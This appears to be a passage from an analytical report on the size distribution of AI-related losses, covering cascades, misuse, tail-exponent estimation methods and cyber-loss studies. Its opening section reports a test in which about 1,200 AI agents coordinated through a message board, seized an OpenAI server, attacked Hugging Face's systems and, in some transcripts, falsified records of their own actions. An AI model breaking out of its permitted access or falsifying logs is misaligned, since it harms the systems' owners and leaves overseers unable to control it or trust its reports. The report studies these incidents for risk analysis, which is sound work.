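| 27 June | Agents in an earlier run are already using a shared message board | An alert leads to an investigation, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents have taken control of an internal software server | OpenAI takes the server offline, and testing resumes on 7 July |
| 8 July | A new message board appears and gains over 50 agents within a few hours | None |
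| 11 July | About 700 agents join the attack, and their code runs on Hugging Face's systems | None |
| 12 July | Access grows from one server process to several computing clusters in under 13 hours | Many agents' runs end at once, for unknown reasons |
| 13 July | Last significant attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off access |
| 19–20 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents to the intrusion and block the test |

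About 1,200 agents used the message board in total. Their number doubled more than five times in the first few hours, from 1 to over 50. The next four to five doublings took several days.

Some of this growth resembles a cascade. One coordinating agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received assignments that traced back to the coordinating agent. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed on the message board that it worked, hundreds switched to the attack.

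But the total number of agents involved seems to have depended mainly on how many were available. Many joined only after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part in it. When nearly every agent that can join does, the number of available agents determines the size of the event, just as the distribution of losses can take its shape from the distribution of exposure. The board also let one message reach every agent at once, whereas in a simple cascade each failure triggers only a few others. A message board can therefore make the number of failures that each failure triggers fat-tailed, which replaces the exponential cutoff in the distribution of cascade sizes with a second power law.

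The average number of recruits per agent does not show whether the process was near the critical ratio of 1. If all 1,200 agents traced back to one founder, there would be 1,199 recruitments among 1,200 agents, or about 0.999 each. Any large cascade that starts with one member and ends has an average close to 1, whatever the ratio was at the start. A useful estimate of the ratio requires data on how many agents each early member recruited, before the supply of newcomers ran low. It also requires data on small outbreaks that died out, because counting only the large ones would overstate the ratio.

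### Misuse: more attackers or more damage

AI can let more people carry out attacks, increase the damage from each attack, or do both. Bales expects that language models could let a wider range of people mount cyberattacks, on a larger scale. If the new attackers are like the old ones, attacks become more frequent but alpha stays the same. With 100 attacks a year and an alpha of 1.5, about 3.2 attacks a year cause more than ten times the minimum loss, and 0.1 cause more than a hundred times the minimum. With ten times as many attacks, these numbers rise to 32 and 1. The larger losses are still about 32 times rarer, so the tail has the same shape.

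If attackers launch ten times as many attacks, the worst loss of the year grows by a factor of about 10^(1/alpha), which is 4.6 at an alpha of 1.5 and 22 at an alpha of 0.75. The same increase therefore matters more when the tail is fatter. If AI instead makes every attack ten times as damaging, alpha again stays the same, but the number of losses above any large amount rises 32-fold at an alpha of 1.5.

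New attackers may also be less capable than existing ones. Suppose 10,000 newcomers with an alpha of 3 each launch one attack a year on top of the original 100 attacks. The total number of attacks rises about a hundredfold, but the number that exceed a hundred times the minimum rises by only 10 per cent. The far tail still has the skilled attackers' smaller alpha. A surge in AI-assisted fraud could therefore make the average attack milder while leaving the largest attacks about as likely as before.

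AI can change the shape of the tail if it removes whatever limits the size of an attack. According to AI Central, the British engineering firm Arup lost £20 million after criminals used deepfake copies of colleagues on a video call to persuade employees to approve a transfer. The loss could not exceed what the employees were able to transfer. An attack through a flaw in widely used software has a much higher limit. Trout and colleagues cite Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026 that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. An attacker with such a model could reach a large share of the world's computers through one flaw. Defenders could use the same model to find and repair flaws first, so the effect on the tail depends partly on who acts sooner.

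In epidemics, the spread of the disease itself produces the fat tail. Each infected person infects others, and the average number they infect depends on the pathogen and on public health measures. AI would make outbreaks more frequent if it helped more groups release known pathogens. If it helped someone make a pathogen more contagious, it would raise the number of people each case infects and could turn small outbreaks into pandemics. Bales judged in early 2025 that the models of the time probably did not substantially increase the risk of biological weapons spreading, but that this could change.

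### Whether AI speeds up damage more than detection

In the stopped-growth formula, alpha is the stopping rate divided by the growth rate, so it falls if AI speeds up attacks more than the response. In the earlier example, damage doubles every two hours and detection takes one hour on average, so alpha is 2.9. If AI makes the damage double every 30 minutes and cuts the average detection time to 30 minutes, alpha falls to 1.44. The chance that damage exceeds 1,000 times its starting size then rises from 1 in 450 million to 1 in 21,000, even though detection is twice as fast.

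There is some evidence that losses depend heavily on when an attack is stopped. According to IT-Online, Allianz's analysis of its claims found that an AI-enhanced ransomware attack that gets as far as stealing and encrypting data can cost 1,000 times as much as one the victim detects and contains early. It also found materially lower breach costs at organisations that use AI to prevent and detect attacks. Neither result gives the two rates, and better-run organisations may be more likely to buy such tools, which could explain some of the difference in breach costs.

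In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents' code ran on one of the company's server processes on 11 July and eventually on 41, more than five doublings in about two days. If those figures were typical of intrusions and the number of processes were a proxy for the loss, the formula would give an alpha of about 0.27, which is extremely fat-tailed. But the case is not typical, because OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards for the test and believes that the safeguards in its products would have detected the activity. The intrusion is also well known because it became large, and including cases that someone stopped within minutes would raise the estimate of alpha.

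The case is more informative about the response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The first alert in the table came 23 days before OpenAI blocked the test. The stopping rate in the formula must therefore account for the time people need to understand an alert and decide what to do, which faster monitoring does not shorten.

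A fixed delay of this kind multiplies every loss without changing alpha. If nobody acts for eight hours overnight, damage that doubles every two hours grows 16-fold, and damage that doubles every 30 minutes grows 65,536-fold. Alpha depends on random variation in the delay, so an organisation whose response time is usually short but varies unpredictably can have fatter-tailed losses than one that is always eight hours late.

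The response can also get worse as the damage grows. The agents in the July test developed ways to falsify the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. The falsification they found was on a small scale, but if agents did it widely, the stopping rate would fall as an incident grew, and the tail would be fatter than the formula predicts.

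### Limits on the size of AI harms

Several ordinary safeguards work against these processes, though some of them do less to the shape of the tail than to the average loss.

Rate limits, such as a maximum of 50 payments an hour for an agent, can turn exponential growth into steady growth and so make the tail thin. The limit has to cover all agents together, because a separate limit on each agent would have done much less against the 700 that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

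Staged rollout exposes a few users to a new model before everyone gets it. Suppose a developer releases a model to 1 per cent of users, then to 10 per cent, then to all, and each stage reveals 90 per cent of the serious defects that remain. The average loss from a defect is then 2.8 per cent of what it would be if everyone got the model at once. The losses roughly follow a power law with an alpha of 1, because a defect is a tenth as likely to reach ten times as many users. If each stage reveals only half the remaining defects, the average loss is 28 per cent of the all-at-once figure and alpha is about 0.3. Staged rollout therefore spreads out the sizes of losses and fattens the tail, but this is an improvement because nearly all the losses are smaller.

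A human reviewer who catches 90 per cent of bad transactions of every size makes losses ten times rarer but leaves alpha unchanged. Alpha rises if scrutiny increases with size. For example, it rises by 1 if every tenfold increase in the amount adds one more independent reviewer who also catches 90 per cent. This gain depends on the reviewers being independent, and a good enough deepfake could deceive all of them together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, which summarises a study by the economist Martin Eling, cites data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development showing that physical harm is more than twice as frequent in AI systems without human oversight as in fully supervised ones. These data only describe how often harm occurs, so they reveal little about the largest losses.

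Shutdown limits damage only if operators know everything they have to shut down. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported that all workloads of the model family were shut down by 23 July, but later found another version and shut it down on 29 July. Shutdown can also disrupt a business that depends on the system. The Zurich study advises firms to check whether they can reverse an AI system's decisions, replace the service, or switch it off without stopping critical work. Allianz treats losses from inadequate fallback arrangements as a separate category, where the initial event may be unrelated to AI.

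Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, expect such limits to work in general. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people, procedures and regulation have to adapt first. They also argue that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model. A model that writes an email lacks the context to distinguish marketing from phishing, but email filters and alert recipients can still stop the attack. Slow adoption limits exposure, and the resilience they want to fund raises the stopping rate and reduces the loss from each failure.

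Surveys that Trout and colleagues cite partly support this picture. About 60 per cent of business leaders say they have slowed AI projects because they worried about errors. But business spending on the most advanced AI grew by over 300 per cent in 2025, and only one in five businesses report having a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

Rapid adoption by itself does not make the tail fat if people find defects reasonably soon. If a defect spreads only as usage grows, and usage grows by 350 per cent a year (Trout and colleagues' estimate for 2023 to 2025), the damage doubles about every five and a half months. The mean loss is then infinite only if detection takes eight months or more on average. If detection takes one month on average, alpha is about 8. Slower adoption would therefore help mainly against defects that stay hidden for a long time. It would not slow an update that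 a provider sends to all its existing customers in a day, or an attack that spreads through systems already in use, so the normal-technology argument is stronger for new uses of AI than for failures in established ones.

Resilience also depends on harms occurring separately. Bales argues that AI-related harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the concentration of wealth and power could interact and become much worse than the sum of their separate effects. If each harm multiplies the others, the total resembles a product of factors, which tends towards a lognormal distribution. But many of these harms build up over years, so there is no single event to measure.

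### Types of harm and their likely processes

| Type of harm | Likely process | What would thin the tail | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error that affects one user or vehicle | Inherited exposure | Limits on the value at stake in each decision | Moderate: many cases, but the largest losses are allegations |
| One defect in many copies | Thin-tailed if victims notice it; an alpha near 1 if some defects are almost invisible | Complaint channels, regular checks for hidden errors | Weak: early insurance claims, no data on victims per defect |
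| Failure at a shared supplier | Inherited exposure, up to the size of the largest provider | More reliable large suppliers, fallback systems | Good for concentration, none for the sizes of failures |
| Spread between AI agents | Exposure to a shared channel, with some cascading | Isolation, limits on all agents together, rapid shutdown | One detailed case, from a test with some safeguards off |
| AI-assisted intrusion | Growth until someone stops it | Faster and more consistent response | Weak: claims analysis from one insurer and one detailed case |
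| AI-assisted fraud | Inherited exposure, with more frequent attempts | More approvals for larger payments | Weak: individual cases |
| Release of a pathogen with AI help | Cascade of infections | Public health measures that lower the ratio | None from AI cases |
| Interacting social harms | Multiplication, without a single event | Resilient institutions | Theoretical argument only |

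## Estimating a tail exponent from few observations

Several of the processes described so far imply a specific value of alpha, such as 0.5 for a cascade in which each failure triggers an average of exactly one other. To check such a value, analysts have to estimate alpha from a record of losses, where only the largest events are informative about it. The standard methods come from work on subjects such as city sizes, wars and insurance claims.

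### Straight lines on log-log plots

On a plot with two logarithmic axes, the exceedance probability of a power law is a straight line with a slope of −alpha. The oldest way to estimate alpha is to fit a line to the data on such a plot and measure its slope. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) traces this practice to Pareto's work on wealth in the late 19th century.

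The method can mislead because other distributions also look straight over a limited range. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential, and all three plots looked roughly straight. The slope can also be badly wrong even when the data do come from a power law. They also compared several methods on 10,000 values generated with a true alpha of 1.5.

| Method | Estimate of alpha | Stated error |
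| --- | --- | --- |
| Line through a histogram with equal bins | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Line through a histogram with widening bins | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Line through the exceedance probabilities, binned | 1.480 | 0.004 |
| Line through the exceedance probabilities, unbinned | 1.4869 | 0.0003 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1.50 | 0.02 |

Even the best line misses the true value by more than 40 times its stated error, partly because each large value affects many points on the plot, so the points are not independent. A high r², the usual measure of how well a line fits, does not show that the data follow a power law, since data from other distributions can also give one. Goldstein, Morris and Yen ran a similar experiment in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* and also found line fits biased and maximum likelihood far more robust.

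### The estimate and its error

Maximum likelihood chooses the alpha that makes the observed losses most probable. For k losses x₁ to x_k above a threshold x_min, the answer is

alpha = k / [ln(x₁/x_min) + … + ln(x_k/x_min)],

which is one divided by the average logarithm of the loss in units of the threshold. Clauset and colleagues add 1 to this because they quote the density exponent. The Hill estimator, common in finance and insurance, is the same formula with the k-th largest loss as the threshold.

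Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $1 million: $1.2 million, $1.5 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million. The natural logarithms of their ratios to the threshold add up to 5.66, so the estimate of alpha is 5/5.66, or 0.88. If the largest loss had been $200 million instead, the estimate would fall to 0.63, while the average loss would rise from $5.7 million to $42 million. The estimate changes much less than the average because it uses logarithms.

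The standard error is alpha divided by the square root of k, the number of events above the threshold. An alpha of 0.9 estimated from 24 events has a standard error of 0.18 and a 95 per cent range of about 0.54 to 1.26. (The exact range, which does not assume normally distributed errors, is 0.58 to 1.29.) If alpha is 0.54, the mean loss is infinite, and a loss above the threshold has a 1 in 42 chance of exceeding 1,000 times the threshold. If alpha is 1.26, the mean is 4.8 times the threshold and the chance is 1 in 6,000.

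Halving the error takes four times as many tail observations. The next table shows the formula's results for an estimated alpha of 1, assuming that 5 per cent of events lie in the tail.

| Tail observations (k) | 95 per cent range for alpha | Events needed in total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 0.60 to 1.40 | 480 |
| 50 | 0.72 to 1.28 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.80 to 1.20 | 2,000 |
| 384 | 0.90 to 1.10 | about 7,700 |

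An estimate of 0.9 would need about 311 tail observations before its range excluded a finite mean.

Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 observations as a rule of thumb for reliable estimates, accurate to about 1 per cent in their examples. That 1 per cent is the bias, meaning the average error over many samples. Single estimates scatter much more widely, as the table shows. The bias is upward, by a fraction of about 1/k, so small samples on average make tails look slightly thinner than they are.

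### The procedure of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman

An estimate of alpha does not show that the data follow a power law. Maximum likelihood can fit very badly if the data come from some other distribution, as *The distinct flavors of Zipf's law* (2019) explains, because the estimate depends only on the threshold and the geometric mean of the losses. If every loss were exactly 2.718 times the threshold, the formula would give an alpha of 1, although identical losses have no tail at all. Clauset and colleagues therefore combine the estimate with two tests:

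1. Treat each observed loss in turn as a possible threshold, and estimate alpha from the losses above it.
2. Keep the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the observed exceedance probabilities and the fitted ones.
3. Generate about 2,500 artificial datasets that follow the fitted power law above the threshold and resemble the real data below it. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on each. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets that lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data lie from theirs.
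4. Compare the power law with rivals such as the lognormal by a likelihood ratio: add up, over all tail losses, the logarithm of each loss's probability density under the power law minus the same logarithm under the rival.

In step 3, a low p-value counts against the power law, because data from a true power law would rarely fit so badly. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law when the p-value is 0.1 or below. Researchers used to experiments, where a low p-value usually supports their hypothesis, can easily mistake it for evidence in favor of the power law.

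In step 4, a positive total favours the power law and a negative one favours the rival. The total has its own p-value, and here a low value means the sign is unlikely to be due to chance. One rival, the power law with a cutoff, multiplies the density by e^(−λx), so very large losses become exponentially rare. The pure power law is the special case where λ is zero, so the version with a cutoff always fits at least as well, and analysts have to check whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce.

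### Lognormal or power law

Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 datasets that people had claimed to follow power laws. Seven failed step 3. Of the other 17, only the frequencies of words in English text made a convincing case for a power law, with a good fit and no plausible rival. They could not rule out the lognormal for any dataset except the sizes of web downloads. For the severity of wars from 1816 to 1980, the tail contains 70 wars, alpha is 0.7, and the comparison with the lognormal is inconclusive, with a p-value of 0.46. Newman had thought the bird sightings were probably lognormal. They pass step 3 with a p-value of 0.55, and the comparison slightly but inconclusively favours the lognormal.

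Small samples make this worse. In simulations with 100 or fewer observations, the power law typically passed step 3 even when the data came from a lognormal or an exponential. A high p-value from a short record of AI losses would therefore provide almost no evidence for a power law.

Distinguishing a power law from a lognormal can require a lot of data. Under the two distributions compared earlier, which share a mean of $3 million, a record of 10,000 losses would contain on average about 10 above $100 million if losses followed the power law and about 9 if they followed the lognormal. The two distributions differ clearly only near $1 billion, and even under the power law, 73 per cent of such records would contain no loss of that size.

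### The choice of threshold

If the threshold is too low, the fit includes losses that do not follow the power law, and if it is too high, few observations remain. In the simulations of Clauset and colleagues, the estimate of alpha worsened quickly as the chosen threshold fell below the true one and slowly as it rose above it, so a threshold that is too high is safer than one that is too low. They needed about 1,000 tail observations to locate the threshold well, though they had deliberately made the test hard.

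The same lognormal illustrates the bias. Its mean is finite, but if an analyst fits a power law to an unlimited supply of its losses, the estimate depends on the threshold:

- With a threshold of $1 million, alpha is 0.85, which implies an infinite mean.
- With a threshold of $10 million, alpha is 1.6.
- With a threshold of $100 million, alpha is 2.4.

If the estimate of alpha keeps rising with the threshold, the tail is probably thinner than a power law. In that case, more data at a fixed threshold would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Analysts check for this on a Hill plot, which shows the estimate for every value of k, the number of largest observations used. They take alpha from a range where the curve is level. Chen and Wang say that in practice k is often between 1 and 5 per cent of the sample, and mention data on AT&T's share price for which the plot has no level range.

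The simple formula for the standard error leaves out uncertainty in the threshold. For deaths in terrorist attacks, where Clauset and colleagues count 547 tail observations, the formula gives a standard error of 0.06 on an alpha of 1.4. They report 0.2, probably because their resampling method chooses a new threshold for each resample. They report an uncertainty of 1,663 on the count of 547.

Doubts about individual losses matter as much. In the example of five losses, dropping the $20 million loss as unreliable would raise the estimated alpha from 0.88 to 1.5 and change the implied mean from infinite to finite. In *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) trim the largest cyber losses because some reported amounts may never have become real costs. Their estimates vary with the estimator and the amount of trimming,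 by enough to move insurance from affordable to prohibitively expensive. In *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) offer an algorithm that finds the threshold automatically while fitting the whole distribution. This removes the analyst's discretion over the threshold but does not make up for missing tail observations.

### The generalised Pareto method

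The Hill estimator always returns a power law, because it assumes one. The generalised Pareto method allows for thin tails as well. It models the amount y by which a loss exceeds a high threshold u:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) = (1 + xi × y/beta)^(−1/xi),

where beta sets the scale and xi the shape. If xi is positive, the tail is a power law with an alpha of 1/xi. If xi is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and if xi is negative, losses have a maximum. Chen and Wang cite the theorem behind the method: if the excesses settle into a stable shape as the threshold rises, that shape must be a generalised Pareto distribution.

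This flexibility makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of xi is about (1 + xi)/√k, so with 24 events, an alpha of 0.9 corresponds to a xi of 1.11 with a 95 per cent range of 0.27 to 1.96. The equivalent range for alpha is about 0.5 to 3.8, compared with 0.54 to 1.26 for the Hill estimator. Estimating an alpha near 1 to within 0.1 takes about 1,540 tail observations, four times as many as with the Hill estimator.

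Analysts often check the fit with a mean-excess plot, which shows the average amount by which losses above each threshold u exceed it. The plot is flat for an exponential and rises as u/(alpha − 1) for a power law. Chen and Wang warn that the check fails when the mean is infinite, because there is then no finite true average to estimate. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses such a plot for deaths in 72 historical epidemics, and Chen and Wang list those deaths among the cases with an alpha below 1.

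### Dependent and growing data

All these formulas assume that losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. If the 24 losses in the example came from six shared failures that each cost four similar firms about the same amount, the record would hold six independent observations, and the 95 per cent range would be 0.18 to 1.62.

Growth in the average loss can make a thin tail look heavy. Suppose losses are exponential in each of three years, with equal numbers of events, and the average loss starts at $1 million and grows as fast as Trout and colleagues' index of AI usage, 4.5-fold a year. The pooled losses average $8.6 million, and 1 in 420 exceeds $100 million, compared with 1 in 115,000 for a single exponential with the same average. An analyst who pooled the years would therefore see a heavy tail, although each year's losses are thin-tailed. The analyst can adjust for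 growth by dividing each loss by a measure of exposure, or by letting the parameters change over time. Dacorogna and colleagues describe a threshold method that takes the second approach, and other researchers have applied it to cyber losses. Both approaches need more data, and neither corrects for large losses being more likely to be recorded.

### Why the sample mean usually falls short

When tails are fat, much of the true mean comes from losses so rare that a typical record contains none of them. *What You See and What You Don't See* (2020) splits the mean into a visible part, from losses up to the largest observed loss K, and a hidden part, from losses above K. For a power law, the hidden share is (x_min/K)^(alpha − 1). The table uses Newman's rule of thumb for K.

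| Alpha | Single losses below the true mean | Averages of large samples below the true mean | Hidden share of the mean, 100 losses | Hidden share, 10,000 losses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | 93% | 91% | 66% | 43% |
| 1.2 | 88% | 83% | 46% | 22% |
| 1.5 | 81% | 67% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 10% | 1% |

The problem is milder for skewed distributions without a power-law tail. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) calculates that 69 per cent of lognormal values fall below the mean when σ is 1, and 84 per cent when σ is 2.

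Some of Taleb's published figures overstate the effect. He writes that 92 per cent of observations fall below the mean under the "80/20" rule, where a fifth of people own four fifths of the wealth. The correct figure is 90 per cent, because that rule corresponds to an alpha of 1.16. Elsewhere he gives 98 per cent for a Pareto distribution, which requires an alpha of about 1.02. He also says that an average under the 80/20 rule needs about 100 billion observations to become as stable as the average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. At an alpha of 1.16, his own method gives between 3 billion and 40 billion, depending on how lopsided the distribution is.

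Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, repeats the exercise with a different baseline, giving both distributions the same average deviation. He reports that matching 30 normal observations takes 120 from a Student distribution (a symmetric bell curve with power-law tails) with an alpha of 3, 543 from a Pareto with the same alpha, and more than a billion under the 80/20 rule. The formula he uses for this step does not follow from his definition of the rate at which averages settle. That definition gives about 45, 70 and a million. Even a million observations is far more than any record of AI losses contains, so his main point still holds.

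His remedy is to estimate alpha first and calculate the mean from it. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses this type of calculation and, with smaller wars included, finds an average war death toll almost three times the sample average. When alpha is near 1, small errors in estimating it still change the calculated mean a lot. An alpha of 1.3 estimated from 100 tail observations has a range of about 1.05 to 1.55, which puts the mean anywhere from 2.8 to 23 times the threshold.

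The largest loss on record is a poor guide to the size of the next record for the same reason. Taleb's example is a levee built to withstand the worst past flood, although that flood must have exceeded the previous worst one. Under a power law with an alpha of 1.5, a loss that breaks the record is on average three times the old record. Under an exponential distribution, it exceeds the old record by only the mean loss, on average.

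### What a small sample can settle

A range for alpha can rule out thin tails even when it is too wide to show whether the mean is finite. In the generalised Pareto example with 24 events, the range for xi is 0.27 to 1.96, which excludes zero, the value for an exponential distribution. By the same formula, if the estimate equals the true value, excluding zero takes about 16 tail observations when alpha is 1, 35 when it is 2 and 62 when it is 3. Estimating alpha precisely when it is near 1 takes hundreds of observations.

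One very large loss can be enough to reject a thin-tailed distribution. If 24 losses follow an exponential distribution, the chance that the largest exceeds all the others combined is about 1 in 350,000. Under a power law with an alpha of 0.9, the chance is more than 1 in 4. Taleb makes a similar argument about the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, whose partners described their losses in 1998 as a ten-standard-deviation event. The chance of such an event is about 1 in 10^23 under a normal distribution and about 1 in 200 under a power law with an alpha of 2. Even someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure of the normal distribution beforehand should therefore abandon it.

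A run of modest losses cannot confirm a thin tail, because even with an alpha of 1.5, 46 per cent of records of 24 losses contain no loss above ten times the minimum. In real data, too, the exponential is easier to exclude than the lognormal. Clauset and colleagues could exclude the exponential for 21 of their 24 datasets, but could hardly ever exclude the lognormal. The three datasets for which they could not exclude the exponential had between 39 and 196 tail observations, so the small numbers of observations calculated above are a minimum and do not guarantee that the exponential can be excluded.

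For some decisions, ruling out thin tails is enough. Clauset and colleagues give the example of network engineers, who can plan for overloads once they know that the tail is heavy, whether or not it is a power law. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* argues that precaution should guide policy wherever risks are both systemic and extreme, a rule that can be applied without a precise alpha. Similarly, an operator deciding whether to cap an AI agent's payments does not need a precise alpha, since a cap is worth having under any heavy tail.

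The choice of distribution matters to an insurer setting a price, because the price depends on the mean. It also matters to anyone extrapolating far beyond the record, since distributions that are indistinguishable within the data can differ enormously further out. In the earlier comparison of the lognormal with the power law, a firm exposed to a $1 billion loss cannot ignore the difference, though one that cannot lose more than $100 million can.

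## Cyber losses as a comparison

Among losses with a record long enough to fit a distribution, cyber losses most resemble AI losses. Many come from software that thousands of firms share, or from attackers who search that software for weak points. Researchers have measured them in stolen records, victims and dollars. Most of their estimates of the tail exponent alpha lie between 0.4 and 0.8, which implies an infinite mean unless losses have an upper limit. However, many of these estimates come from counts of records or victims, and the exponent for dollars can be quite different.

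### Stolen records

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 thefts and losses of personal data, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. The largest, at the retailer TJX, exposed more than 90 million identities. They fitted a power law by maximum likelihood to events above about 70,000 identities and obtained an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1. At this alpha, ten times as many events produce about 27 times as many stolen identities. The average loss per event therefore grows as events accumulate, and the internet seems to become more dangerous even if attackers and defenders stay the same. The number of events per year rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, while the distribution of sizes barely changed.

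They tested the power law against only one alternative, the stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than any power law but more slowly than an exponential. It did not improve the fit for losses above 70,000 identities. They did not test the lognormal.

In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) fitted more than 20 distributions to the whole range of sizes of 2,253 American data breaches since 2005, using records from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The lognormal was the only one they could not reject, with a p-value of 0.21. That p-value is probably too high, because they tested the curve against the same data they had used to fit it, without refitting it to simulated data as Clauset and colleagues recommend. Breaches above a million records also depart from the fitted curve. Edwards and colleagues suggest this could be due to chance, a separate process for large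 breaches, or fuller reporting of them.

Edwards and colleagues rejected the power law for breaches of all sizes, but Maillart and Sornette had claimed one only for the tail. Edwards and colleagues call that tail indistinguishable from the tail of their lognormal, and their published parameters support this. For malicious breaches, the median is 3,141 records and σ is about 3.3. A power law fitted to an unlimited sample from this lognormal would have an alpha of 0.57 above 70,000 records, 0.76 above a million and 0.94 above ten million. Maillart and Sornette found 0.7, which is in the middle of this range. The lognormal's mean is finite, but at about 680,000 records it is more than 200 times the median.

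### A ceiling on breaches, and a trend

Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015), in *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy*, repeated the exercise with more data and breaches from all countries. They kept the 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015, which were about 7 per cent of all events but accounted for over 99 per cent of the records. A plain power law gives an alpha of 0.51. Their preferred model limits breaches to a maximum size that grows over time, and its alpha falls from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Under that model, a breach above 50,000 records in 2015 had a 10 per cent chance of exceeding ten million.

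A ceiling makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on where the ceiling is. Wheatley and colleagues used the 50 largest breaches to estimate a ceiling of about 200 million records, which they expected to grow by half within five years. They warned that the method cannot foresee new kinds of breach, and noted that Facebook already held data on 1.4 billion users. In 2017, Yahoo announced that a 2013 theft had affected all three billion of its accounts, far above the estimated ceiling. In the simplest model from Wheatley and colleagues, which has a constant alpha of 0.47 and a ceiling of 152 million, the mean breach above the threshold is 3.1 million records. Raising the ceiling to three billion increases that mean to about 15 million.

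The two groups also disagree about whether breaches are getting larger. Edwards and colleagues found no trend in size or frequency over ten years, even among breaches of 500,000 records or more. They calculate that, even with no underlying change, the total number of exposed records would rise by 282 per cent or more from one year to the next about 18 per cent of the time. Wheatley and colleagues found that breaches grew larger over time, while the number of large ones stayed nearly constant at about 76 a year. Part of the difference may be geographic, since large breaches became more frequent outside the United States, and Edwards and colleagues left these out. Nearly 40 per cent of the events in the combined database also have no recorded size.

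### Why large organisations matter

Breaches vary in size partly because organisations do. Maillart and Sornette found that the largest breaches at organisations of a given size grow as the number of employees to the power 1.3. Organisation sizes have an alpha of about 1, so the largest breaches should have an alpha of 1/1.3, or 0.77. This is within the error of the 0.7 they measured, so differences in organisation size could explain most of the tail. They infer that once intruders are inside an organisation, taking many records is not much harder than taking a few.

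Large organisations also suffer breaches more often. Wheatley and colleagues matched 735 breaches to 400 of the 4,950 firms listed on American stock exchanges, and found that nine of the ten largest firms had had at least one. A firm's chance of a breach grows as its market value to the power 0.6. The size of the worst tenth of breaches grows as market value to the power 0.66, but levels off for firms worth more than about $10 billion.

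Together, these two results imply an exponent close to the measured one. If firm values have an alpha of 1, the extra attention that large firms get lowers alpha among the victims to 0.4. Dividing 0.4 by 0.66 gives 0.61 for breach sizes, compared with the 0.57 that Wheatley and colleagues estimated for 2007. The agreement is rough, because the size effect stops at $10 billion and they model firm values with a lognormal distribution.

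Edwards and colleagues did not find the size effect in a preliminary check of American universities, where, to their surprise, enrolment had no significant link to the size of a breach. Enrolment may be a poor measure of how many records a university keeps.

### Losses in dollars

Databases of monetary losses are smaller and less complete. The Advisen database that Peters and colleagues used lists more than 132,000 cyber events from 2008 to 2020, but only 3,792 have both a dollar amount and the firm details needed for their analysis. The 668 losses in the information sector have a median of $37,740 and a mean of about $12 million. One loss of $5 billion makes up about 62 per cent of the sector's total. The largest of the 146 losses in education is $26 million, about 17 per cent of that sector's total. A single exponent for all industries would therefore hide large differences between them,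 though a sector with few losses can also look less extreme by chance.

The most widely cited estimate in dollars comes from Eling and Wirfs (2019), who extracted 1,579 cyber incidents from a database of operational losses (losses from failed processes, people and systems). They fitted a generalised Pareto tail whose parameters could vary with time and firm characteristics. Chen and Wang report the alpha from this study as 0.6 to 0.7, which implies an infinite mean. Eling and Wirfs concluded that cyber losses differ from other operational losses, but according to Dacorogna and colleagues, another group with a database of 30,000 cases concluded that the two are very similar.

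Dacorogna and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the expected loss is finite, which puts alpha above 1. They analysed more than 200,000 complaints about cyber crime to the French Gendarmerie, the police force for rural and suburban areas. They regard the result as good news for insurers, because a risk must have a finite mean to be insurable.

The difference probably comes from who the victims are. The Gendarmerie covers 95 per cent of French territory but only 55 per cent of the population, and its complaints come from individuals and from companies outside the big cities. These victims have less to lose than a multinational bank. Each complaint also covers only one victim, so a widespread attack is recorded as many small losses. Both features thin the tail. The result is useful for insuring small French businesses, but it is weak evidence about the worst attack that could hit France.

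### Attacks on many firms at once

In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (September 2026), Max Henderson and five colleagues tried to build a record that counts all the victims of one failure or attack as a single event. They took cyber insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and used Google's language model Gemini to label each one as a one-off loss or part of a shared event. This produced over 150 events with at least two victims each, from more than 5,000 claims. They then checked 300 claims of each kind by hand and found four errors among those labelled as part of a shared event and none among those labelled as one-off losses.

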